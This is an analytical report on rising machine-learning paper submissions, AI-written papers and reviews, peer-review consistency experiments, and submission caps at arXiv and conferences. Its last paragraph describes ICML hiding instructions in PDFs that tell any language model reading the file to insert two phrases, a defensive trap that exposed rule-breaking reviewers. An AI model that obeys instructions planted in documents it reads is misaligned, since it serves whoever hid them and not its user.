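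These numbers do not cover machine learning itself, because Kusumegi and colleagues left out the core AI categories to keep the boom in AI research from distorting the result. The effect could be larger there. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) examined 1.12 million papers and found the most AI-modified text in computer science. It also found more AI-modified text among first authors who post preprints often. This is consistent with AI raising output, but authors who already write a lot may simply be more inclined to use AI.

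*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that dating an author's adoption of language models by their first flagged paper produces an apparent rise in output even if the models have no effect. Suppose an author posts one paper a month on average, with random variation, and a detector flags one paper in five by chance. The month before the first flag has no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to have fewer papers, 0.8 on average. Later months face no such condition and average 1, so output appears to rise by 25 per cent. In general, a detector that flags a share f of papers creates a false rise of f/(1 − f).

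They then repeated the arXiv analysis with real data. The AI detector gave an average effect of 0.36 on a logarithmic scale, or about 43 per cent. Flagging abstracts that contained an ordinary word such as "data" gave 0.37, and flagging papers at random gave 0.30. The AI detector still gave 0.11 when they applied it to a period before ChatGPT.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepting that the artefact is real but arguing that it explains only part of the rise. When they made random flags as common as the detector's, the detector still gave an effect 13 to 20 per cent larger. They also compared the output of authors flagged in 2023 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024, which avoids the problem with dates. Output was 17 to 25 per cent higher in the later period, although this comparison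 has no control group and so includes any general growth. Their most cautious test, which added future adopters to the control group, gave an effect of 7 per cent. The equivalent tests on data from before ChatGPT found no effect.

A range of 7 to 25 per cent is therefore easier to defend than the original 36. Even this increase may not be caused by AI, because researchers might start using a language model just when they have more to publish. The figures also cover the models of 2023 and early 2024, which could polish an abstract but do much less of the research. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of such evidence, cites a separate estimate that adopters' output was 15 per cent higher in 2023 and 36 per cent higher in 2024. If that estimate is right, the effect was already growing.

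### Signs of AI in the 2026 submissions

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accepts submissions all year, so its numbers do not depend on a deadline. It received about 150 papers a month in 2024, up from about 100 the year before (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, *2024 TMLR Annual Report*, 2024). In late 2025, 500 submissions arrived in about 60 days, or about 250 a month. By June 2026, 500 arrived in 19 days, or nearly 800 a month, and the editors introduced annual quotas for authors.

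AI may have contributed to the rise in submissions to TMLR, but so may a change at the journal. In October 2025 TMLR announced that selected papers could be presented at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. This gave researchers a new route to the big conferences, and some of the extra papers may have come from people who would otherwise have submitted to a conference directly.

In September 2026 Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, wrote on the journal's blog that he had asked to talk with the people who submitted ten papers it was about to reject without full review. Most could not answer questions about the basics or the technical details of their work. This sample is too small and selective to show how common the problem is, and AI is not always the cause. Han Xiaoguang, who started the Chinese appeal against counting papers, interviewed a third-year undergraduate who had submitted a paper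 to ICLR as first author but could not explain clearly what was new in it. A doctoral student had supplied the idea, and the undergraduate had run the experiments in two months.

The 2026 NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view rather than report experiments, allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. According to the NeurIPS blog, the chairs checked 969 submissions with Pangram, a commercial AI detector. They rejected 178 (18.4 per cent) without review. For another 123, they asked the authors for evidence that they had developed the content themselves.

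The result depended heavily on the detector's settings. Pangram divides a paper into passages and reports the percentage it classifies as AI-generated. With its standard passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7 per cent of submissions scored at least 90 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent of submissions when the passages were about 100 words long.

The chairs preferred the shorter passages because Pangram might flag a long one in which AI had written only a small part. But Pangram also misses more AI-written text when the passages are shorter. When the chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers, all ten scored at least 90 with the standard passages, seven with 100-word passages, and none with 50-word passages. For 101 of the 178 rejections, the chairs also considered evidence other than the score, such as an author's other submissions or a missing declaration of AI use.

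Comparing two years with the same settings avoids some of this difficulty. With standard passages, the share of position papers scoring at least 50 rose from 28.5 per cent in 2025 to 70.5 per cent in 2026. In samples from the datasets track, it rose from 5.6 to 43.7 per cent. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT's release, reached 50.

AI writing therefore spread very quickly, but some of the AI-written papers may have been submitted even without AI. As an illustration, if the main track matched the datasets track, the number of papers scoring at least 50 would have risen by about 12,200 in a year when total submissions rose by 9,100. At least 3,100 of them would have replaced papers that people used to write themselves.

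### How much of the acceleration AI explains

If arXiv had kept growing at its 2016–2024 rate, it would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. It received 40,363, so the earlier growth rate does not explain about 15,600 of them, or 39 per cent.

If every author had adopted a language model after September 2024, and adoption raised output by 7 to 25 per cent, this would have added between 1,700 and 6,200 papers, or 11 to 39 per cent of the excess. The original estimate of 36 per cent would have added about 8,900, still well short of the excess. The assumption overstates adoption in this period, because many authors were already using language models before September 2024. The effects measured with early models are therefore too small to explain the surge, so either newer tools raise output much more or something else has changed.

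Newer AI tools probably account for most of the excess since 2024. The other explanations are weaker because training a researcher takes years, the career incentives are old, and arXiv's count excludes resubmissions. Submissions also accelerated at arXiv, ICML, ICLR and TMLR within about a year of each other, and The Decoder reported that arXiv attributes part of its surge to language models. Attributing most of the excess to AI is still an inference, since none of these studies measured how many of the 2026 papers would not exist without AI.

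Some of those papers are probably sound research. Many scientists find it hard to write in English, and a language model can help them publish work they would otherwise have finished late or not at all. Kusumegi and colleagues found larger gains for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions (89 per cent on bioRxiv) than for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries (40 per cent). This difference fits that explanation, but the artefact that Renault and colleagues identified could also produce it. The artefact grows with the share of papers that the detector flags, so a group that uses AI more would show a bigger rise for that reason alone.

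ICLR's experience with newcomers is also mixed. At its 2026 conference, about 20 per cent of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. They thought many of these submissions were clearly low-quality or AI-generated, but described many others as excellent.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues looked for a wider decline across 2.5 million papers published from 2015 to 2025 (*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, 2026). The number of computer-science papers grew faster after 2022, but the researchers found little sign that the writing had deteriorated. For example, the use of scientific terms continued to increase, and computer-science papers continued to adopt a standard structure. However, these measures would not detect a worthless experiment in a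 well-written paper, and the data end before the surge of 2026.

Good prose has become a less reliable guide to good research. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. A reviewer who once spotted weak papers by their clumsy writing now has to examine the method and results.

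## Reviewing capacity and the reliability of decisions

Each submission needs about three reviewers, and checking its method and results takes each of them hours. NeurIPS has recruited reviewers roughly as fast as submissions have grown, but experienced ones are harder to find. It is hard to tell whether decisions have become less reliable as a result. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers both times, although submissions had risen more than fivefold in between. Submissions have more than tripled since 2021, and nobody has repeated the experiment.

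### The hours that reviewing takes

NeurIPS received 30,709 papers in 2026, which at three reviews each makes about 92,000 reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a proper review takes two hours, which gives a total of about 184,000 hours, or 92 years of work for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Nearly three-quarters of those hours went to papers the conference rejected.

The figure of two hours per review is an assumption. If a careful review takes four, the total doubles to 368,000 hours. Neither total includes the area chairs' work or the weeks in which reviewers discuss papers with the authors and each other. Even at two hours a review, the 9,134 papers that NeurIPS gained between 2025 and 2026 added about 55,000 hours.

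The average reviewing load at NeurIPS was no higher in 2025 than in 2014. In 2014 most reviewers had four papers and nobody had more than five. In 2025 the conference had 20,518 reviewers for 21,575 papers, which at three reviews per paper is just over three reviews per person. However, many of the same people also review for ICML and ICLR.

### Reviewers, area chairs and submissions

The 2014 figures in the table come from Lawrence's *A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2021). The others come from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which compiled them from the conferences' reports.

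| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer | Area chairs | Submissions per area chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 1,678 | 1,474 | 1.14 | 92 | 18.2 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 15,671 | 13,640 | 1.15 | 1,393 | 11.2 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1.05 | 1,663 | 13.0 |
| ICLR 2024 | 7,262 | 8,950 | 0.81 | 624 | 11.6 |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 0.63 | 823 | 14.1 |

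NeurIPS has published two sets of reviewer and chair counts for 2025. Its program chairs thanked 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs, while its fact sheet lists 21,921, 1,985 and 240. The fact sheet probably covers more than the main track, since a NeurIPS post about the datasets track reports 41 senior area chairs there, and 199 plus 41 is 240. The reviewer counts do not add up exactly, perhaps because some people reviewed for both tracks. The table uses the smaller numbers because the 21,575 submissions are for the main track alone.

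Between 2014 and 2025, NeurIPS submissions grew 12.9-fold and the number of reviewers grew 13.9-fold. Su and colleagues' claim that the supply of qualified reviewers cannot keep pace with submissions could still be true, because a list of reviewers' names does not show who is qualified or how many hours each person spent reviewing.

Recruiting enough reviewers also gets harder as submissions grow. To maintain its 2025 ratio of reviewers to submissions in 2026, NeurIPS would have needed about 29,200 reviewers, 8,700 more than the year before. That increase is nearly six times the size of the 2014 reviewer pool. Most of the additional reviewers would have had to be new to the conference or returning after a break.

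The shortage is clearer among senior area chairs. *Position: Want Better ML Reviews?* (Zhong, 2026) reports that the main track had 195 of them in 2024 and 199 in 2025, while submissions rose by 38 per cent. The average number of papers per chair therefore rose from about 80 to 108.

In its *2025 Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines*, NeurIPS asked senior area chairs to read every area chair's written recommendation, and gave them one week in August to discuss papers with the area chairs and make initial decisions. A senior area chair with 108 papers would have to handle about 15 a day, on top of a normal job. Zhong argues that senior area chairs in this position will fall back on the average score. That would be a problem because they are supposed to catch the cases in which the score is misleading.

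### Experience and new topics

In their reflections on the 2025 reviewing process, NeurIPS's program chairs wrote that they had to take more area chairs from people who nominated themselves, so more area chairs were new to the role at NeurIPS. They also warned that recruiting on this scale makes papers more likely to go to less experienced reviewers.

Reviewers' subject knowledge is a separate problem. People now come to NeurIPS from fields as far apart as statistical physics and psychology, and topics such as language models have grown faster than the number of people who know them well. The program chairs wrote that even experienced reviewers may struggle with a topic whose expert community is still forming. Recruiting more reviewers does not solve this problem, because such topics have few established experts.

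Lei Mao, an area chair who specialises in accelerated computing, described a mismatch of this kind in *NeurIPS 2025 Area Chair Experience* (2025). The organisers put Mao on the datasets track, although Mao had not worked on datasets for many years, and turned down a request to switch. Mao had only seven papers that year and found them manageable. The following spring, ICML assigned Mao 16, more than any previous conference had, and Mao found the workload hard (*ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, 2026). One person's experience cannot show how common such mismatches are. However, NeurIPS said in *Refining the Review Cycle* that for 2026 it would try to give each area chair papers from a single subject area, so the organisers evidently saw room for improvement.

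Efforts to prevent cheating may also have worsened the matching of reviewers to papers. Some reviewers have used their bids to get assigned papers by friends who would return the favour, so the 2025 program chairs relied less on bids and more on automatic matching. They thought this was worthwhile, though it probably introduced new errors.

The program chairs also noticed a new source of error in the discussions. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or criticised the paper when only the area chair could see their comments. A higher score after the authors' reply may therefore mean the reviewer was tired of arguing.

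The program chairs were nonetheless optimistic about the decisions, which generally agreed with the reviewers' scores. This agreement is reassuring about how the chairs used the scores, but only reviewing the same paper twice can show whether three other reviewers would have given similar scores.

### The 2014 and 2021 consistency experiments

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs in 2014, chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random for independent review by two committees. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random but divided the area chairs by hand, so that both committees covered the whole subject. Each committee ran the full process, and authors replied to each separately. The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it. Reviewers did not know which papers were in the experiment, but area chairs did, and may have treated them slightly differently.

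Four papers dropped out, leaving 166. Cortes and Lawrence report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees both accepted 22 of these, both rejected 101 and disagreed on 43.

The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, again about a tenth of submissions. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of them. That percentage is not quite comparable with the one from 2014 because, as Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery*, the 882 include 118 papers that their authors withdrew, on which the committees could not disagree. The table excludes the withdrawn papers.

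| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers decided by both committees | 166 | 764 |
| Both accept | 22 | 99 |
| One accepts, one rejects | 43 | 203 |
| Both reject | 101 | 462 |
| Share of decisions that differ | 25.9% | 26.6% |
| The same for two random committees | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Share of accepted papers the other committee rejects | 49.4% | 50.6% |
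| The same for two random committees | 73.8% | 73.8% |

The benchmark is what would happen if both committees drew papers out of a hat. Suppose each accepts a share *a* of the papers. The first accepts a paper and the second rejects it with probability *a*(1 − *a*), and the reverse is equally likely, so they disagree on a share

2*a*(1 − *a*)

of all papers. In both years the committees accepted about 26.2 per cent of the papers they decided, which gives 38.7 per cent. With the withdrawn papers included, the 2021 benchmark is 35.1 per cent and the measured disagreement 23.0.

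Real committees therefore did better than chance, but they eliminated only about a third of the disagreement that chance would produce.

People quote the result in two ways: the committees disagreed on about a quarter of all papers, or each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The second sounds much worse, but both describe the same decisions. The first percentage is lower because its denominator includes the many papers that both committees rejected. If *d* is the share of all papers on which the committees disagreed and *a* is their average acceptance rate, the share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected is *d*/(2*a*). For 2014 that is 0.259 divided by 0.524, or 49 per cent.

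Huang warns that 50.6 per cent appears in accounts of both experiments with opposite meanings. It was the share of accepted papers that the other committee also accepted in 2014, but the share that the other committee rejected in 2021.

### Why two committees disagree

Cortes and Lawrence traced most of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. Their model divides each score into three parts:

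score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + this reviewer's own view of this paper.

"Quality" here means only the part of a score on which reviewers agree. The model's estimated variances, from a fit to about 6,000 scores, were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for the reviewer's own view. After a correction for leniency, half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. Some disagreement is to be expected, because reviewers judge novelty and importance as well as whether a proof is correct.

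Even this probably overstates how much reviewers agree. With these variances, two individual reviewers' scores should correlate at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence considered that consistent with the correlation of 0.55 they measured between the committees' average scores. But averaging three reviews reduces the variance from individual opinion, so the averages should have correlated at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75.

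Discussion may explain the gap. Reviewers of a paper read each other's comments and move their scores closer together, so the model overestimates how much they agree about quality. Huang describes the same problem in ICLR scores. A second committee has a different discussion, so its scores can converge on a different value. Arbuzov and colleagues instead chose the amount of noise that reproduces the 0.55. On that basis, only about 29 per cent of the variation in individual reviews reflects quality on which both committees would agree.

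More reviews per paper would make decisions more reliable, though each additional review helps less. A second reviewer halves the variance due to individual opinion, but a third removes only another sixth of the original variance. At NeurIPS's current size, a fourth review of every paper would take another 61,000 hours, assuming two hours per review.

### Whether growth has made decisions less consistent

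Submissions multiplied by 5.4 between the two experiments, while disagreement went from 25.9 to 26.6 per cent. The correlation between the committees' average scores was also similar, at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. If growth had badly damaged reviewing by 2021, the damage should have appeared in these figures. Disagreement was already high before most of the growth, so returning to a conference of 1,700 papers would not remove it.

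The comparison could still miss a moderate decline. The first experiment included only 166 papers, so given sampling error alone, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 8.

The disagreement rate is also an insensitive measure of review quality, because even two committees choosing at random would disagree on only 38.7 per cent of papers. In Huang's simulation of the 2021 experiment, making reviewers roughly twice as noisy raised disagreement only from 21.9 to 25.6 per cent. Individual reviews could therefore have become considerably worse between 2014 and 2021 without a detectable rise in the disagreement rate.

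The number of reviews per paper may have changed too. Papers in 2014 had at least three, while Huang infers from public records that four was usual in 2021. An extra reviewer should make a committee more consistent, so it could have offset a small decline in individual reviews.

Both experiments took place at a single conference, before ChatGPT and before submissions grew to today's level. Huang found no later randomised experiment and instead analysed 134,912 public reviews from ICLR, covering 2017 to 2025. The method estimates how much of each year's scores reflects quality that reviewers agree on, then simulates two committees reviewing the same papers. With each year's actual number of reviewers, the committees would disagree on 20 to 25 per cent of papers. While submissions grew 24-fold, the disagreement rate rose by 0.25 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from chance.

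In one version of the analysis, with the number of reviewers held at two, disagreement rose by 0.62 points a year, which chance is unlikely to explain. But the share of papers that authors withdrew before a decision also grew, from none in the 2017 data to a quarter in 2025. Authors mostly withdraw papers with low scores, on which any two committees would agree. When Huang put the withdrawn papers back, about two-thirds of the increase disappeared.

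These estimates are weaker evidence than an experiment. For 2021 with four reviewers, Huang's method gave 21.9 per cent disagreement, whereas the real NeurIPS committees disagreed on 26.6 per cent of the papers they decided. Part of the difference may come from the area chairs, who do not apply a fixed rule to the scores as the simulation does.

*Position: The ML Community Must Build an AI-Augmented Peer-Review Ecosystem* (Wei, Holt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in ICLR's scores for 2019 to 2024, the spread between reviewers of the same paper rises with the number of submissions. However, ICLR changed its scale during those years, from any whole number between 1 and 10 in 2019 to only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 since 2022. Two reviewers who are one step apart now usually differ by two points, so the spread can grow even if they disagree no more than before. Huang's model allows for this change,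 which makes its finding of no clear trend more credible.

Outsiders cannot run the same analysis on NeurIPS, because it publishes few reviews of rejected papers. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) found that accepted papers outnumbered rejected ones 17 to 1 among those with public reviews from 2024, although the conference rejected about three papers for each one it accepted. Only the organisers can determine how consistent its reviewing is at its current size, most directly by running the experiment a third time.

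### Review scores and later citations

Consistent decisions are not necessarily good ones. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that would agree perfectly but select badly because both choose papers by the length of the reference list.

Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations of the 2014 submissions seven years later to see whether the reviewers had recognised important work. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could find, it was 0.22, which is weak but real. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

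The correlation of 0.05 is low partly because it covers only accepted papers. Nearly all of these have high scores, and a measure usually predicts less within a narrow range than across the full one. Height matters a great deal in basketball, for example, but it may predict little about which professional players score most, because nearly all of them are tall. Review scores could therefore be more useful for choosing among all submissions than this correlation suggests.

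Citations are also an imperfect test. Papers on popular topics get more of them, and citation counts leave out companies that use the work without publishing anything about it. Some of the rejected papers had probably improved a good deal before they appeared elsewhere.

The reviewers' confidence in their judgement predicted citations better than the score did, with a correlation of 0.25 for accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which are also easier to cite. The 2014 reviewers had separately marked papers that might have a major impact, and those marks had a correlation of only 0.16 with citations.

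### The dispute over space at NeurIPS 2025

Around the time of the 2025 decisions, some senior area chairs said NeurIPS was making them reject good papers because the venue was too small. In *When Acceptance Isn't Enough*, a post on a reviewing forum, Sylvia quotes an anonymous senior area chair who said that about 400 papers lost their places after reviewers and area chairs had approved them. Another quotation in the post gives a figure of 300 to 400. This evidence is second-hand, but Zhong also cites two named senior area chairs who publicly objected to rejecting papers for lack of capacity.

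The program chairs denied that space had mattered much. They had told senior area chairs about the limit and tracked it, but they wrote that the main track ended up comfortably below the venue's capacity. They said some high-scoring papers were rejected because an area chair had found a serious flaw that the reviewers missed.

Both accounts could be partly true. If senior area chairs knew that space was limited, they may have cut their lists early, which could have left the final total below the limit.

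The acceptance rates fit this explanation, though they cannot confirm it. The 2025 rate of 24.5 per cent was the lowest since 2020, although the program chairs described it as on par with previous years. The rate was between 25.6 and 26.1 per cent from 2021 to 2024, and it returned to 25.7 per cent in 2026. At the 2021–2024 rates, NeurIPS would have accepted between 230 and 330 more papers in 2025. That is fairly close to the number in the allegation, but a slightly weaker set of submissions would also have lowered the rate.

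Mao gives a first-hand account of the datasets track, which the program chairs' denial does not cover. Mao recommended four of seven papers for acceptance. The conference accepted the two with the highest average scores (4.5 out of 6) and rejected the other two, which averaged 4.25 and 4. The track's chairs explained in a note that senior area chairs had ranked all the papers, and Mao suspected that there were too many submissions. A score of 4 means "borderline accept", so the rejections were disappointing for the authors but not outlandish.

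Online complaints are a poor guide to how often this happens. *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners* (2025) compared the scores that ICLR authors reported on Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu with the scores of all submissions. Authors whose papers were narrowly rejected were much more likely to post. On Reddit in 2025, the rejected papers people discussed had an average score of 6.53, compared with 6.45 for the accepted ones. It is therefore normal for a forum to contain many rejected papers with good scores, even in a year without a dispute over space.

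### Acceptance as a filter for readers

Few people can assess every new paper, so many read mainly what the big conferences accept. Acceptance does carry information. In the 2021 experiment, a paper accepted by one committee had a 49 per cent chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 18 per cent for a paper the first had rejected.

However, readers who use acceptance to decide what to ignore will miss many papers that could easily have been accepted. If the 2021 results still hold, a second set of committees would have rejected about 4,000 of the 7,896 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2026 and accepted about as many others in their place.

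Decisions are least certain for papers between the best and the weakest. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the current review process with a model fitted to the two experiments, in which a paper's true quality is whatever reviewers' opinions of it have in common. The top 0.5 per cent of submissions almost always got in. Papers ranked between the top 3 and 10 per cent got in 74 per cent of the time, and those between the top 10 and 25 per cent only about half the time. A paper from the bottom half had a 5 per cent chance, but there are so many of these papers that they made up a tenth of those accepted.

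The conference's selection of papers for talks and "spotlights" is no more reliable as a guide to what to read. In 2021 each committee chose between 25 and 29 such papers, and they agreed on three. Beygelzimer and colleagues also concluded that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. Very good papers are hard to tell apart, so stricter selection leaves more of the result to individual taste.

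Resubmission raises a paper's chance of eventually being accepted. Suppose a paper has the same chance at every conference and is submitted up to three times. A strong paper with a 74 per cent chance at each attempt gets in somewhere 98 per cent of the time, and a borderline paper with a 50 per cent chance gets in 88 per cent of the time. A weak paper's chance rises from 5 per cent to 14 per cent. Readers who wait for acceptance will therefore eventually see nearly all the strong papers, some of them a year late, along with more of the weak ones.

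## Submission caps, AI reviewers and redesigned review

In 2026 arXiv and several conferences began limiting how many papers a person may submit, but submissions kept rising. AI already writes or edits a large share of reviews, with or without permission, and in a randomised comparison at ICML, banning it barely changed papers' scores. A more radical proposal is to give full reviews only to the most promising papers. This has saved over 40 per cent of reviewers' hours, but so far only in a simulation.

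### arXiv's monthly limit

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to submitting two papers per calendar month. According to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematics social network Mathstodon, the limit covers all subjects together and includes papers that moderators reject, but not papers that a co-author submits. Since 2024, arXiv has also allowed each person no more than three active submissions at once.

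Boboris, who announced the limit for arXiv, said there used to be an obvious maximum number of papers one person could produce, so moderators could restrict anyone who far exceeded it. AI has made that maximum hard to determine. September's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers.

The tickets may be a bigger burden than the papers themselves. If arXiv's 300 or so moderators split September's papers equally, each would get about 135. At 30 seconds a paper, that is little more than an hour's work for the month. Real workloads are uneven, and several moderators may look at the same paper. The strain probably comes mostly from popular categories and from papers that need more than a glance.

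Research groups can easily get around the limit. As telescoper (2026) pointed out on the blog In the Dark, it applies only to the submitter, so co-authors can take turns submitting. A team of five could still post ten papers a month.

The main objection is that the cap limits scientific output to suit the time moderators have. A researcher who finishes three sound papers in October has to delay one or find a co-author to submit it. The announcement calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI, and Boboris does not defend two a month as the right rate of publication. That is a fair answer for a few months, but it will become less convincing if the cap stays and moderation does not improve.

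arXiv still received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education. One month cannot show whether the cap worked, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. If the daily rate had kept growing at its average pace since September 2024, October would have brought about 42,900 papers. At the faster pace of 2026, it would have brought about 44,200. The cap might therefore have kept out 700 papers, or 2,000, or none, since an ordinary month could easily miss a forecast by that much.

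The calendar adds to the uncertainty. September and October both had 22 weekdays, so submissions per weekday rose by 4 per cent, although the daily average barely changed. China's week-long national holiday in early October may also have reduced submissions. Some authors may have held papers back until November, in which case the cap delayed those papers without reducing the total.

arXiv could learn more from its own records. If people who used to submit five papers a month now submit two, and their co-authors submit no more than before, the cap is working. If the co-authors' submissions rise to match, it is not.

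### Limits at conferences

ICLR set two limits on submissions per author for 2027. Nobody may be an author of more than 20 papers, or of more than one paper that has no eligible reviewer among its authors. An eligible reviewer is someone who has had a paper accepted at a major machine-learning conference or journal. If authors are still over a limit when the full papers are due, the organisers reject their excess papers at random.

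For 2027, CVPR, the leading computer-vision conference, has kept its 2026 limit of 25 papers per author and added a similar one-paper rule. TMLR's quotas are annual.

Fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors exceeded the limit of 20 papers the year before, according to ICLR. The organisers found it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but worried that a lower limit could hurt junior researchers whose supervisors expect to be co-authors. The limit mainly stops an eligible, established researcher from lending their name to dozens of newcomers' papers.

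The rule for new authors affects more people. A fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, and about 40 per cent of those, or 8 per cent of all submissions, had authors with several such papers. If these authors had two papers each, the rule would have removed half of these papers, or 4 per cent of all submissions. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the rule blocked a similar share, 3.6 per cent.

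In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the rule did not improve the quality of accepted papers. Newcomers, meaning authors in their first cycle, made up 29 per cent of the pool but led 76 per cent of the blocked papers. However, the researchers assumed that newcomers are as able as everyone else. At ICLR 2026, papers without a reviewer among their authors did much worse than the rest, so the real rule may keep out weaker papers than the simulated one did.

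ICLR's organisers acknowledged that the rule will keep out some good submissions, for example from researchers who have published only in other fields. They also warned that it gives newcomers a reason to offer "gift authorships" to eligible researchers who did none of the work.

Submissions to ICLR 2027 roughly tripled despite submission limits. The total might have been higher without them, but a rule that blocks about 4 per cent of submissions cannot do much to slow growth that large.

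Some venues have gone further. STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, will limit each author to five submissions in 2027. It will also publish every submission under its authors' names, partly to make them accountable for their work.

ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) limits the total number of papers reviewed instead. The service reviews papers for computational-linguistics conferences. It received about 17,000 in May 2026, 38 per cent of them from authors for whom it could find no publication record. From October 2026, it plans to review only as many papers as its reviewers can handle. A paper that comes with a qualified reviewer or chair gets a place, and the others enter a lottery for any spare capacity. This keeps the workload in line with the supply of reviewers, which a per-author limit cannot do, but a newcomer's paper may go unreviewed because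 it loses the lottery.

### AI-written reviews

Pangram, the company whose detector NeurIPS used on its position papers, estimated that about 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. That would be about 16,000 of the 76,139 reviews.

ICLR (2025) allowed reviewers to use AI, but required them to disclose it and held them responsible for the result. After complaints about poor AI-generated reviews, the organisers ran two detectors on every review. They told area chairs which reviews both detectors had classified as entirely AI-generated, and asked them to treat this as one sign of low quality. The organisers did not want to punish reviewers who had judged a paper properly and used AI only for the wording.

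*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which five detectors, run on 50,156 reviews, frequently classified human reviews polished by AI as AI-written. Some of the reviews in the 21 per cent may therefore contain a person's own judgement.

The distinction matters because AI seems to judge papers less well when nobody corrects it. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, compared ratings across more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews rated ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak, so the leniency looked like favouritism towards AI writing.

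When Sharma and colleagues had language models write whole reviews, the ratings were too close together to separate good papers from bad. An AI reviewer's scores can therefore be consistent across runs and still be useless. If a model gave every paper a 6, for example, running it three times would add no information. Three human reviewers' errors partly cancel out, but repeated runs do not remove an error that the same model makes every time.

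### ICML's comparison of two policies

ICML 2026 tested the effect of banning AI from reviewing. Its conservative policy prohibited language models altogether. Its permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors required the conservative policy for 29 per cent of the 23,918 main-track papers. The organisers randomly assigned a tenth of the remaining papers to it and left the rest under the permissive policy.

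| | Moved to conservative policy | Left under permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Reviews that Pangram classified as human-written (sample) | 58.8% | 37.0% |

The policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions. Reviews were 7 per cent longer under the permissive policy, and area chairs rated them 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved this advantage, so the area chairs may partly have been rewarding longer text.

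The organisers also randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either policy to one of the two, and 940 papers had reviewers from both groups. On the same paper, the two groups' scores differed by an average of 0.002 points. Reviews written under the permissive policy were again longer, but this time area chairs did not rate them higher.

These results show the effect of a policy rather than the effect of AI, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 respondents, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the conservative policy admitted using a language model. Under the permissive policy, 36.5 per cent admitted a prohibited use, such as drafting part of the review.

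Moving a paper to the conservative policy raised the share of apparently human-written reviews by 22 percentage points. If AI help raises a review's score, the averages in the table would therefore differ by only about a fifth of the true effect. Given the sampling error, AI help could raise scores by up to about a quarter of a point without producing a detectable difference. Sharma and colleagues found a leniency of 0.25 points on ICLR's ten-point scale, which is equivalent to about 0.14 on ICML's scale and below that limit, so the two findings are compatible.

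ICML also hid instructions in the PDFs for reviewers under the conservative policy, to catch those who broke it. The instructions told any language model that read the file to use two particular phrases. This identified 398 reviewers who were also authors, and the organisers rejected 497 of their papers. But the method flagged only 1.5 per cent of reviews under that policy, far below the rate of use that reviewers admitted. It works only if a reviewer uploads the file to a language model and leaves the phrases in the review.

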